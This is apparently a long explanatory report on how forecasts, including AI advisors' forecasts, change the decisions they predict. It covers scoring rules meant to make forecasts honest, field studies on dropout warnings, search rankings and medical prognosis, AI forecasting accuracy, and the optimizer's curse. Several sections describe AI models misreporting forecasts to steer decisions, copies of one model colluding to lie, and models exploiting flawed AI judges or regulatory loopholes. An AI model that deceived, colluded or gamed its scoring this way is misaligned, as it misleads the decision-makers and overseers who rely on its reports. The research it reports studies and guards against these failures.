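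| A 5 percent, B 10 percent | Honest | A | 0.30 |
| A 60 percent, B 70 percent | Honest | B | 0.36 |

When both advisors understate A's chances, either can gain 0.30 by telling the truth, because the decision-maker then takes A and the other advisor's lie is exposed. If one advisor overstates B's chances, the decision-maker takes B and the honest advisor scores higher. The proof generalises these examples. An equilibrium is a situation in which no advisor can gain by changing only their own report, and in any equilibrium every advisor expects a score of zero. If a lie changed the decision or misstated the chances of the chosen action, at least one advisor could expect more than zero by being honest, so the situation would not be an equilibrium.

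Hudson also proved that a symmetric scoring rule can achieve this only if it is zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to create these incentives for honesty by accident. The incentive is weaker for actions the decision-maker doesn't take, because an advisor loses nothing by telling a small lie about them. A very large lie is risky, because a competitor could gain from the error by persuading the decision-maker to take that action.

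#### The toy experiment

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks. Each task had eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. Another neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences received the forecasts and was more likely to take actions whose predicted results it preferred. Hudson deliberately let the training process reward the forecasting models for their influence on the decision.

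Without any remedy, the models became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, because they learned to misdescribe actions that were hard to predict. At that point the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept rising.

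Another experiment by Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training between two different forecasts from the same model removed this behaviour faster and more completely than just removing the reward for influence. Hudson suggests that the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions during this training. The results held under several changes to the set-up, including a different scoring formula and more than two forecasts. But the tasks were tiny, and the decision-maker's options and preferences were much simpler than a real organisation's.

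### Where the assumptions fail

#### Advisors who know different things

Hudson's main proof assumes that all the advisors know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, zero-sum scoring can reward the same trick that the solar and wind market rewards. Suppose X knows the true probabilities for A and B, but Y mistakenly believes that A succeeds 50 percent of the time and B 55 percent. If both report what they believe, the decision-maker takes A, and X gains only 0.01 for being slightly more accurate about it. If X instead reports 5 percent for A, the most optimistic forecasts are 50 percent for A and 55 percent for B. The decision-maker then takes B, and X gains about 0.20 because Y's forecast for B is far off.

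Y would lose by repeating this mistake and might eventually learn to avoid it, so the trick may not work for long. In Hudson's experiments, zero-sum training still worked when forecasts differed somewhat. But those forecasts came from a single model, and separate advisors with different data could disagree much more. Hudson lists this as an open problem for the theory.

#### Collusion and copies

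Under zero-sum scoring, the advisors' total score is always zero, so lying together neither raises nor lowers it. If X and Y both want the decision-maker to take B for reasons unrelated to their scores, they can both report 5 percent for A and score zero, as they would if both were honest. The only safeguard is that either advisor could gain by breaking the agreement.

That safeguard is weaker if X and Y are copies of the same AI model. A copy that expects the other to report whatever it reports has no reason to think it can win by defecting. Hudson's training method avoids this by holding one forecast fixed while adjusting the other, so training rewards accuracy as if the fixed forecast came from an independent competitor. But the method doesn't guarantee how the finished model will behave if it can work out that it is competing with itself.

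Competition between advisors can expose a mistake only if at least one of them doesn't make it, so shared training is a problem even when the advisors aren't acting strategically. Two models that learned from similar data may both underestimate A for the same reason. They then get the same score, the decision-maker takes B, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

#### Actions nobody takes

Most of these rewards depend on the results of actions somebody took. They can remove the reason to lie about a rejected action, but they can't reveal an honest mistake about it. If the forecaster in the bridge example sincerely believed that the new repair method would cost $110 billion, a better scoring rule would not have changed the forecast.

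Random choice is the exception, because it produces results for actions that looked bad. Hudson shows that with competing advisors, the decision-maker can limit the random choice to actions they would be willing to take if they knew the truth. This avoids catastrophic experiments and still gives advisors a strict incentive to be honest about every option that might be tried. A government could similarly run small trials of the runner-up policies, although a local trial may not show what a national programme would cost.

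#### A fixed list of options

All these theorems start with a list of actions. If the list describes the actions too vaguely, the forecast can still influence how people carry them out. Hudson's example is a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A prediction that they won't enjoy the meal might lead them to order something cheap, which makes the prediction come true.

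More detail helps, and the method remains practical even when the list is very long. The decision-maker can split the options into two groups, ask which group to choose from, and repeat with the chosen group. About ten rounds are enough for a thousand options.

But an option that isn't on the list won't be found, no matter how many rounds there are, and no one's score includes the lost value described in the previous section.

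The rewards also differ in which options they encourage an advisor to suggest. Suppose the advisor thinks of action C, which succeeds 80 percent of the time. Under the share scheme, suggesting C raises the advisor's expected payment from 0.36 to 0.64. Under zero-sum scoring, the advisor gains nothing if the competitors understand C equally well. Under plain squared error, the advisor would rather suggest an action that is certain to fail. A share of the result therefore has an advantage over the other methods when an advisor is supposed to invent options as well as assess them, provided the decision-maker can measure the result.

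### Which AI systems have this incentive

Large language models begin by learning to predict existing text, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that the usual training formula is a strictly proper scoring rule. At this stage the model's predictions can't change the text, so the model gains nothing by trying to steer outcomes. The same is true of a forecasting system that learns only from past events.

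The incentive is strongest when developers keep training a system to maximise accuracy after people start acting on its forecasts, and credit it for results that those forecasts influenced. Retraining a system on newer data without rewarding it for that influence tends to produce performatively stable forecasts instead. Random choice with reweighted scores, zero-sum scoring, and subtracting the unavoidable error are mainly useful for systems trained on the consequences of their own advice. They would do little for a chatbot that gives advice but is never scored on it.

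Hudson describes other ways steering could arise. A system might search among possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. A system trained only on historical data might also keep pursuing accuracy in a new situation where it knows it can influence the outcome.

Competition between products could have the same effect without any system trying to steer. Suppose a company tests twenty advisors and keeps the one with the most accurate record. An advisor that happens to be too pessimistic about risky projects will direct the company towards safe ones, which are easier to forecast, so it may well be the one the company keeps. This could happen with present AI systems, or with human consultants, if clients judge them only on their forecasts for the actions the clients took.

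Hudson's toy models learned to steer because the experiment directly rewarded them for it. This result makes the mechanism credible but gives little evidence of how often ordinary commercial training would produce steering. Shared mistakes, untested forecasts and missing options don't depend on training that rewards steering, so they can already affect anyone who uses an AI advisor to compare plans.

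## Field studies and experiments with predictive systems and AI advisors

Theory can show that a forecast might change a decision, but not how often or by how much. The effect is hard to measure because people normally see only one forecast, and nobody knows what they would have done with a different one. Researchers have found ways to measure it for school dropout warnings and search results. In medicine, they have explained how an accurate forecast can harm patients, but they have less direct evidence that this happens. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on ordinary questions, but we can't infer from their accuracy how their forecasts affect the options people consider.

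### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a computer system that estimated each public middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about the student and the school, such as test scores, family income and school size. Staff could log in to see the estimate and a label of low, moderate or high risk. About 11 percent of students got the high-risk label and 6 percent the moderate one. The department recommended looking at high-risk students first. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no specific instructions for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response.

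Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined risk predictions for about 215,000 eighth-grade students. The risk labels sorted students well. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70 percent of high-risk students.

Accurate sorting doesn't show that the warnings helped anyone, because a warning that helps a student graduate makes its own prediction wrong. To measure the effect of the labels, Perdomo and colleagues compared students on either side of the system's cutoffs. For example, a student whose estimated chance of graduating was just under 75.5 percent was labelled high-risk, while a student just over it was labelled moderate-risk. Students this close to a cutoff are almost identical on paper, so if one group graduates more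 often, the label is the most likely reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity.

| Change of label at the cutoff | Estimated gain in on-time graduation | 95 percent confidence interval | Students near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 points | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 points | 2,746 |

Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. A gain of five points would be impressive, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Even with a decade of statewide data, the study was too small to settle the question, because the estimate relies only on students very close to a cutoff. With the same estimate of 4.8 points, Perdomo and colleagues would have needed roughly twice as many of these students to rule out zero.

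The method also doesn't capture the system's full effect. Schools may have helped moderate-risk students too, which would shrink the difference at the cutoff. Staff who looked at the estimates instead of the labels would have treated borderline students alike. A student with a 30 percent chance of graduating might benefit much more or much less than one with a 75 percent chance.

The estimates were consistently too pessimistic. Among groups of students who graduated 80 percent of the time, the system had estimated the chance of graduating at about 35 percent for White students and about 60 percent for non-White students. The warnings' effect on graduation is unlikely to be the main reason, since the gap for White students is 45 points and the estimated effect of a high-risk label is only five. A school that worked down the list from the lowest estimate would have reached White students before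 non-White students who were equally likely to drop out.

The labels were meant to change who graduated by changing which students a school chose to help. Perdomo and colleagues could measure only the effect on graduation. If the true effect was zero, we can't tell whether schools ignored the labels or gave help that didn't work. Earlier trials of similar systems suggest that both are possible. In one, the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades, and they had struggled to implement the system.

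Perdomo and colleagues also found that schools hardly needed individual predictions. Facts about a student's school and district were enough to pick out a group that was just as suitable for help. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts, which suggests spending more on those schools instead. The software showed staff a list of students, which could help them choose among students but didn't present school-level spending as an option. The list may have made staff less likely to think of that option, though the researchers didn't test this.

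### Search rankings and clicks

A search engine's ranking is also a kind of forecast, because it predicts which results a user will find most useful. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much the ranking itself changes what people click on. They had in mind the case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The EU's top court upheld the decision in 2024.

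The researchers built a browser extension and recruited 85 people to install it. Each time a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension did one of three things at random: it left the page alone, swapped two of the top results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too fast to notice. From September 2023 to January 2024, they collected 45,625 usable clicks, almost all of them on Google.

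| Where the extension put Google's top result | Share of clicks it received |
|---|---|
| First place | 43 percent |
| Second place | 24 percent |
| Third place | About 16 percent |

Moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by more than 40 percent, even though it linked to the same page. Adding advertisements and shopping boxes reduced them further. On searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, the combination cut clicks on the top result by 66 percent, but these searches made up only 3.2 percent of the data.

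Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the results to estimate what they call performative power, which is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm:

performative power = the largest value, over all the changes the platform could make, of the average change in outcome per search

Nobody can test every possible change, but any single test gives a minimum value for performative power. Moving the top result to third place lowered its share of clicks by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power by this measure is at least 0.27. *Performative Prediction* adds the condition that users don't influence one another. If they do, measuring the full effect would require changing the results for everyone at once, which only the platform can do.

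Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, even if Google had ranked it second or third. Almost any of these rankings would therefore appear correct if a search engine checked it against users' clicks. In the theory's terms, they are all close to performatively stable. Quality still mattered, since Google's own top choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did there.

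This randomised experiment on people's ordinary searches found a large effect, which is good evidence that a forecast can change which option people choose. Its main weakness is the sample, since the researchers recruited people they could reach personally. But the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in Britain.

The experiment can't show whether rankings change which options exist, because the extension only rearranged existing pages and their owners never saw the new order. Website owners often rewrite their pages to rank higher, which is much like drafting a bill to get a better score.

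It is also unclear how well the result applies to advice about serious decisions. A bad click wastes a few seconds. A minister choosing between five policies will presumably read past the first, and has staff who will object if the order looks wrong. An AI advisor that lists options from best to worst could still strongly influence which ones people read carefully, especially if the list is long.

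### Medical forecasts that doctors act on

Hospitals often judge a predictive model by how well it separates patients who will do well from patients who will do badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can pass this test because it is harming patients.

In one example, a cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts who will survive for six months and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the model gives them low scores and they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited from it.

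To illustrate what happens to the model's record, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and radiotherapy doesn't affect their survival. The usual measure of how well a model sorts patients is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

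| Policy | Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 percent | 50 percent | 60 percent | 0.60 |
| Treat only patients with high scores | 70 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent | 0.70 |

The new policy causes a tenth of all patients to die within six months when they would otherwise have lived longer, yet the model's AUC improves. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model was a success.

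A higher AUC can mean that patients are better or worse off, depending on what the hospital did before. If the centre had previously treated nobody, and the treatment helped the patients with high scores, starting to treat them would also raise the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out each combination for a simple case, in which a hospital used to treat everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups.

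Calibration is more informative here. The model predicted that 50 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 30 percent did, so a careful hospital would notice that something had changed. van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their simple case, a model that changes treatment can stay calibrated only if those changes affect no one's outcome. A forecast that remains perfectly calibrated after doctors start using it has therefore not improved their decisions. The hospital would naturally retrain the model on the new data, however, and the model would then correctly predict 30 percent survival, removing the sign that something had changed.

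This work consists of proofs and simulations. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), co-written by van Amsterdam, uses imagined cases instead. In one, a hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. A model estimates a 9 percent chance for a certain kind of transplant patient. These patients no longer get the machine, more of them die, and the retrained model estimates that the next one has no chance. As in the bridge-repair example, nobody tries the option that would expose the mistake, so if the machines improve in the meantime, the hospital won't learn that these patients could now survive.

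#### Evidence from cardiac arrest

The evidence from real patients is about doctors' forecasts rather than a model's. Many people remain in a coma after their hearts are restarted, and doctors may withdraw life support if they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, which seems to confirm the forecast.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how many patients who died after a cardiac arrest might have recovered. They studied 1,431 deaths from one centre's registry, covering 2010 to 2022. Of these patients, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological outlook. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, possibly after doctors had held back some treatment. Three or four specialists reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and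 leaving hospital if full treatment had continued.

| Threshold for the chance of recovery | At least one specialist put it at or above the threshold | Every specialist did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 913 patients (64 percent) | 227 patients (16 percent) |
| 5 percent | 443 patients (31 percent) | 70 patients (5 percent) |
| 10 percent | 203 patients (14 percent) | 18 patients (1 percent) |

Elmer and colleagues emphasise the figure of 64 percent, but that count is generous because it requires only one of three or four specialists to see a one-in-a-hundred chance. The specialists' median estimate was below 1 percent, though they knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. The table suggests that most of the forecasts were right and a minority were doubtful, but it can't show which patients would have lived.

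A better test is to follow patients whose doctors did not act on the forecast. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) did this with 101 patients in eight German hospitals. The patients were still in a coma after three days, and their doctors kept them on life support for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had recovered reasonably well.

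Single tests were sometimes badly wrong. Of the 29 patients who had their eye reflexes tested in the first week and later recovered, 5 lacked the normal reflexes, which is a standard sign of a hopeless case. But no patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days recovered well. This is reassuring about current guidelines, which tell doctors to combine several tests, but it isn't proof. With at most 33 recoveries to check against, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 9 percent. The study also left out patients whose doctors withdrew treatment early, though their test results looked like those of the patients who did badly.

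In all these medical cases, the forecast changes the doctors' choice of treatment, which changes the patient's result. The transplant example, though hypothetical, comes closest to showing a forecast remove an option, because doctors stop considering the machine for a whole group of patients. Van Amsterdam and Balcarcel and their colleagues both recommend the same kind of study to replace hypothetical reasoning with data. Researchers would randomly choose which doctors or hospitals get the model, then compare how their patients do rather than how accurate the model is.

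### How accurate AI forecasters are

In 2026, the best AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events. Until recently, poor forecasting was a reasonable objection to letting AI systems influence decisions.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular tournaments between AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) gives the average score of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

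| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals won the latest round by a margin that could easily be due to chance. They still did better as individuals, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the previous season. The choice of bots matters a great deal. A team of all 274 entrants scored −12.1, so a decision-maker who picks an AI forecaster carelessly may get much worse forecasts than the headline result suggests.

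In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of forecasting. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in August, de Neufville (2026) wrote that AI forecasters were now close to human performance, having argued the opposite a year earlier. De Neufville works with a company that makes an AI forecaster, but the public leaderboard supports the revised view, since AI systems hold five of the top ten places.

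Some comparisons are weaker because they use questions whose answers were already known, which an AI system with web search may find. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes one system that narrowly beat the superforecasters' median on old questions, with an average squared error of 0.108 against 0.111. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65 percent of its search results, which might be enough to explain the small lead. Live tournaments avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet.

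#### Questions that matter to decision-makers

Critics now mostly argue about which questions the tests contain. About half the dispute over ForecastBench concerns questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, where forecasters can see the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters and found that none reliably beat the price they were given. The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median. Matching the superforecasters on these questions may therefore take little more than copying the price well, and no such price exists when a decision-maker is choosing between unpublished drafts.

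Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test questions are too easy to look up. One is whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, and another is whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company says its clients ask about new situations with little data. Good Judgment sells forecasting services, so it has an interest in this objection, but the examples support the objection.

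Choosing a policy requires conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) regards ordinary forecasting, such as predicting whether the Democrats will win, as largely solved, and lists conditional forecasting first among the remaining challenges.

Conditional questions are hard to score when the condition never comes true, and they can mislead even when the forecast is accurate. Congress usually passes stimulus bills during a recession. A good forecaster would therefore say that unemployment will probably be high if Congress passes one, and would usually be right, even if the bill lowers unemployment. A legislator deciding how to vote needs to know what difference the bill would make. The usual forecasting record doesn't show whether an AI system can estimate that difference.

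Forecasting tournaments also provide little evidence about how a forecast changes events, since a bot's prediction about the World Cup, for example, has no effect on the players. An AI advisor's assessment of a draft, however, may determine whether anyone finishes writing it.

### Measuring which options people draft

None of these studies measured whether a forecast changed which options people wrote down. Wisconsin's schools chose among students on a list, the search users chose among existing pages, and the doctors chose whether to continue a known treatment. Tournament organisers write the questions before any forecaster sees them.

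An AI advisor that suggests options could also affect the range that decision-makers consider. It might mostly reuse existing ideas, adding few options they hadn't already thought of, or it might rate its own suggestions too highly. Forecasting tournaments can't reveal either problem, because the systems in them don't propose options.

A direct test of how forecasts affect drafting would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask people with experience of policy work to draft a programme for rural clinics. Everyone would read the same briefing, which describes several approaches, and the software would save every version they wrote. The researchers would then assign drafters at random to four groups:

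| Group | Can check a draft's forecast while writing? | Limit on the forecast cost? |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes, as often as they like | No |
| C | No, only after submitting | Yes |
| D | Yes, as often as they like | Yes |

Comparing groups A and B would show how a forecast affects drafters when there is no limit, which is roughly the situation Dutch parties are in. Group C would show how far drafters adjust to a score they can only guess, as Joyce says congressional drafters sometimes do. Group D is closest to a congressional committee that can get private estimates.

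The forecaster should contain a deliberate mistake. Suppose mobile clinics are the best approach in the briefing, but the forecaster overestimates their cost and puts them just above the limit. The main result would be the share of drafters in each group who submit a plan for mobile clinics. If that share is 40 percent without a forecast and 20 percent with one, about 80 drafters per group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The saved versions would also show whether drafters tried mobile clinics and dropped them after seeing the forecast, or never tried them.

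The researchers would need to measure the range of proposals separately, because a forecast could widen it. A drafter who learns that the obvious plan is too expensive may look for a cheaper one that nobody in group A would think of. Judges who don't know which group a proposal came from could sort the proposals by approach and rate each one's quality. The most useful comparison is between each group's best proposals, since a decision-maker needs only one good option. To detect gaming, independent experts could estimate each plan's cost over 20 years and check whether the drafts that did well on the ten-year forecast had just moved costs past the tenth year.

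Using AI systems to write the drafts would make it practical to repeat the experiment thousands of times, but the results might not apply to people. A city or company that already uses an AI advisor could run a more realistic version by randomly choosing which teams see the advisor's forecasts before they finish a first draft. The organization would have to keep the drafts that teams abandon, which outsiders cannot see at CBO because its process is confidential. But teams might be more careful about what they write down if they know someone is keeping their early drafts.

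## Searching for the best-scoring draft, and ways to limit it

A committee might ask CBO about a handful of versions of a bill, but an AI system could write a thousand overnight and have an AI forecaster score each one. The version with the best score will usually look better than it is. This is partly luck, because forecasters make errors and the search tends to find a draft that those errors favor. The search can also find a draft that benefits from something the scoring rules leave out. A second forecaster helps with chance errors, but if it follows the same rules, it will produce the same misleading score.

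### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who always choose the option with the best estimate will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, which also applies to choosing the draft with the lowest estimated cost. The chosen draft's estimate is no higher than the estimate for the truly cheapest draft, and the estimate for the cheapest draft is right on average. Since the chosen draft really costs at least as much as the cheapest one, its estimate is on average too low or, at best, exactly right.

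Suppose every draft would really cost $100 billion, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $10 billion.

| Number of drafts | Average estimate for the cheapest-looking draft | Average understatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | None |
| 3 | $91.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 10 | $85 billion | $15 billion |
| 100 | $75 billion | $25 billion |
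| 1,000 | $68 billion | $32 billion |

The understatement grows more slowly with each additional draft, so most of it comes from the first hundred. With a sharp limit, even a few drafts matter. If every draft would really cost $110 billion and the limit is $100 billion, a single draft has a 16 percent chance of scoring under the limit. With ten drafts, the chance that at least one does is 82 percent.

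The problem is smaller when the drafts' true costs differ, because the draft with the lowest estimate is then more likely to be the cheapest. With three drafts that would cost $90 billion, $100 billion and $110 billion, the average understatement is $5.4 billion. The original article gave the equivalent of $2.2 billion, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader pointed out the error.

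The underestimate is also smaller when the drafts' errors are correlated. Each error has a part that all the drafts share and a part specific to each draft, and a search can exploit only the second part. If the correlation between errors is 0.75, the draft-specific part has a standard deviation of $5 billion, and the lowest of 100 estimates is about $12.5 billion too low instead of $25 billion. Versions of the same bill probably share most of their errors. For example, CBO uses its forecast of oil prices to estimate what the government would earn from offshore drilling leases, so a mistake about oil prices affects every version of a leasing bill. The shared error can still be large, but it doesn't grow with the number of drafts.

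### Rules that drafters already know

*25 Reforms For Enhancing Transparency and Accountability at the Congressional Budget Office* (Brady, 2025), a paper from the research arm of a taxpayers' lobby group, describes how Congress often pays for new spending by extending customs fees into the ninth and tenth years of the budget window. The window moves forward each year, so there is always another year of fees to extend. Another example is the first Trump administration's rule on Medicare drug rebates. The rule never took effect, but CBO assumed in its projections that it would and that it would cost money. Several laws then delayed the rule and used the supposed savings to offset other spending.

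A thousand independent estimates of these provisions, or of the five-year wait in CLASS, would all agree because each estimator would follow the rules correctly.

Suppose a forecaster's model always underestimates the cost of new software. The first drafter to benefit may just be lucky, but once drafters notice the pattern, they can exploit it as reliably as a rule. Unlike a rule, though, the flaw would probably show up if a different forecaster looked at the draft.

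Lawmakers can also change how a provision counts. In directed scorekeeping, they use a law or budget resolution to tell scorekeepers how to treat a particular provision. Congress does something similar when it excludes a law from the pay-as-you-go tally, and the Senate's change of baseline in 2025 had much the same effect. Lawmakers with this power have little need to search for a draft that scores well. But they can also use it to close loopholes. Brady wants the Budget Committees to tell CBO to treat the customs fees as permanent, so that extending them would no longer count as a saving.

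### What happens when AI systems search

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied AI models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, tested them on a fixed set of examples, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also tested the final versions on 600 examples not used in the selection.

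Final versions chosen using only 16 examples scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those examples than on the 600 fresh ones. With 256 examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most rewrites after the first round made things worse. In one test, a widely used optimisation program started from an already good set of instructions and reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

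The search still helped. On the question task, even the versions selected with 16 examples were about 14 points better than the originals, though their scores made them look better than they were. Instructions for a small AI model are very different from a health programme, but an AI drafter that keeps whichever bill scores better would be selecting drafts in the same way.

AI systems can also find loopholes in rules. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, took 32 real regulations with loopholes that lawmakers or regulators had later closed, and removed the fixes. They then trained a model to get the best result it could in a simulation of each regulation, without telling it to look for loopholes. The model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes.

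These cases are public history, so they may have appeared in the text the model learned from. But in settings the researchers invented, about two-thirds of the model's distinct strategies matched a loophole they had planted. Even without training on the task, the same model found 54 percent of the historical loopholes when given the same number of attempts, so repetition explains most of the result. Closing each loophole as the model found it didn't end the problem, because the model then found subtler ones.

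Tax law is a harder test because the rules are so long. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested models on 36 known strategies for avoiding US tax. They found the models mediocre overall, though one produced a workable strategy that appears to be new. When the researchers changed a step in each strategy so that it would certainly fail, three leading models still called between 12 and 20 of the 36 viable. Those models are now well out of date, and current ones are probably much better at both finding strategies and noticing when one would fail.

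Scorekeepers can use the same abilities to find loopholes before drafters do. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes translating tax law into a formal language that a planning program can search. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer some guidance on where to look first. They trained models against AI judges that had known flaws, and the models exploited a flaw in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first flaw they exploited was the one with the highest value of

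how often the model already produced that kind of answer × how often the judge wrongly accepted it

The judge's error rate alone was enough to identify the right flaw in only six of the runs. This suggests that, for a budget office, a moderate flaw in scoring a common provision is more urgent than a huge flaw in scoring a provision nobody writes.

### When the drafter and the forecaster share a model

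If an AI drafter and an AI forecaster use the same underlying model, the drafter may not need to search much. Its first draft may already score well with the forecaster, and both may miss the same problem.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. An AI judge marked mistakes it shared with other models as correct, so it gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

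*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even stronger pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research had found 0.1 to 0.3 between people. But the 0.77 is hard to interpret, because Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who reasoned separately but answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the correlation must come from events that nobody could have predicted.

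One small test suggests that a second forecast should come from a model that makes different mistakes from the first. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 ways to divide five forecasts among five models, using 113 questions. The best combination used four of the models. Removing Grok 4, which was only third best by itself, lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the remaining models could easily replace them.

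### Correcting or repeating the estimate

Scoring rules that reward honesty don't solve these problems, because a drafter can search for an honest forecaster's mistakes. One remedy is to correct the winning estimate. Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with what the decision-maker would have expected beforehand. In a simple case,

corrected estimate = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

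Here m is the average cost of comparable programmes, s is the standard deviation of their true costs, and e is the standard deviation of the forecaster's errors. If m is $120 billion and both s and e are $10 billion, then w is one half. A draft estimated at $90 billion then has a corrected estimate of $105 billion, which is over a $100 billion limit.

Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the numbers for comparable programmes and may not know them. If the correction treats all the drafts alike, it also lowers expectations of the winner without changing the ranking, so it doesn't help the decision-maker find a better draft. If the forecaster is less certain about a new approach, the correction moves that draft further towards the average, which can lead the decision-maker to overlook a new idea that really is cheaper. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on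 whether the decision-maker wants to value the winner accurately or avoid a bad choice.

A simpler method is to get a fresh estimate of the winning draft from a second forecaster. The search could not exploit the new estimate's errors, so the average overstatement disappears if the second forecaster is unbiased. In Hu and Tang's experiments, testing the original and final instructions on 64 fresh examples removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

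The fresh estimate needs to come from a different forecaster. According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of the same AI system reduced its average squared error by less than 7 percent. The fresh estimate also has to come after the drafting is finished. If the drafter sees the second estimate, revises the draft and asks again, the second forecaster becomes part of the search.

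Two official estimates can cause political trouble, as the withheld $534 billion estimate of the Medicare drug benefit shows. But that is a reason to agree beforehand on how to use them. Members of Congress would have been better off knowing before they voted that the estimates disagreed.

### Limiting and recording private estimates

Limiting the number of private estimates is less effective than it sounds, because a drafter can learn a lot from each exact number. Suppose a bill has 20 clauses, each with two possible wordings that would actually cost the same. The estimate's errors on the clauses are independent, and their total has a standard deviation of $10 billion. A drafter who changes one clause at a time needs only 21 estimates to find which wording of each clause gets the lower estimate. Using all of those wordings makes the estimate for the bill about $25 billion too low on average,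 which is as much as for the best-scoring of 100 unrelated drafts.

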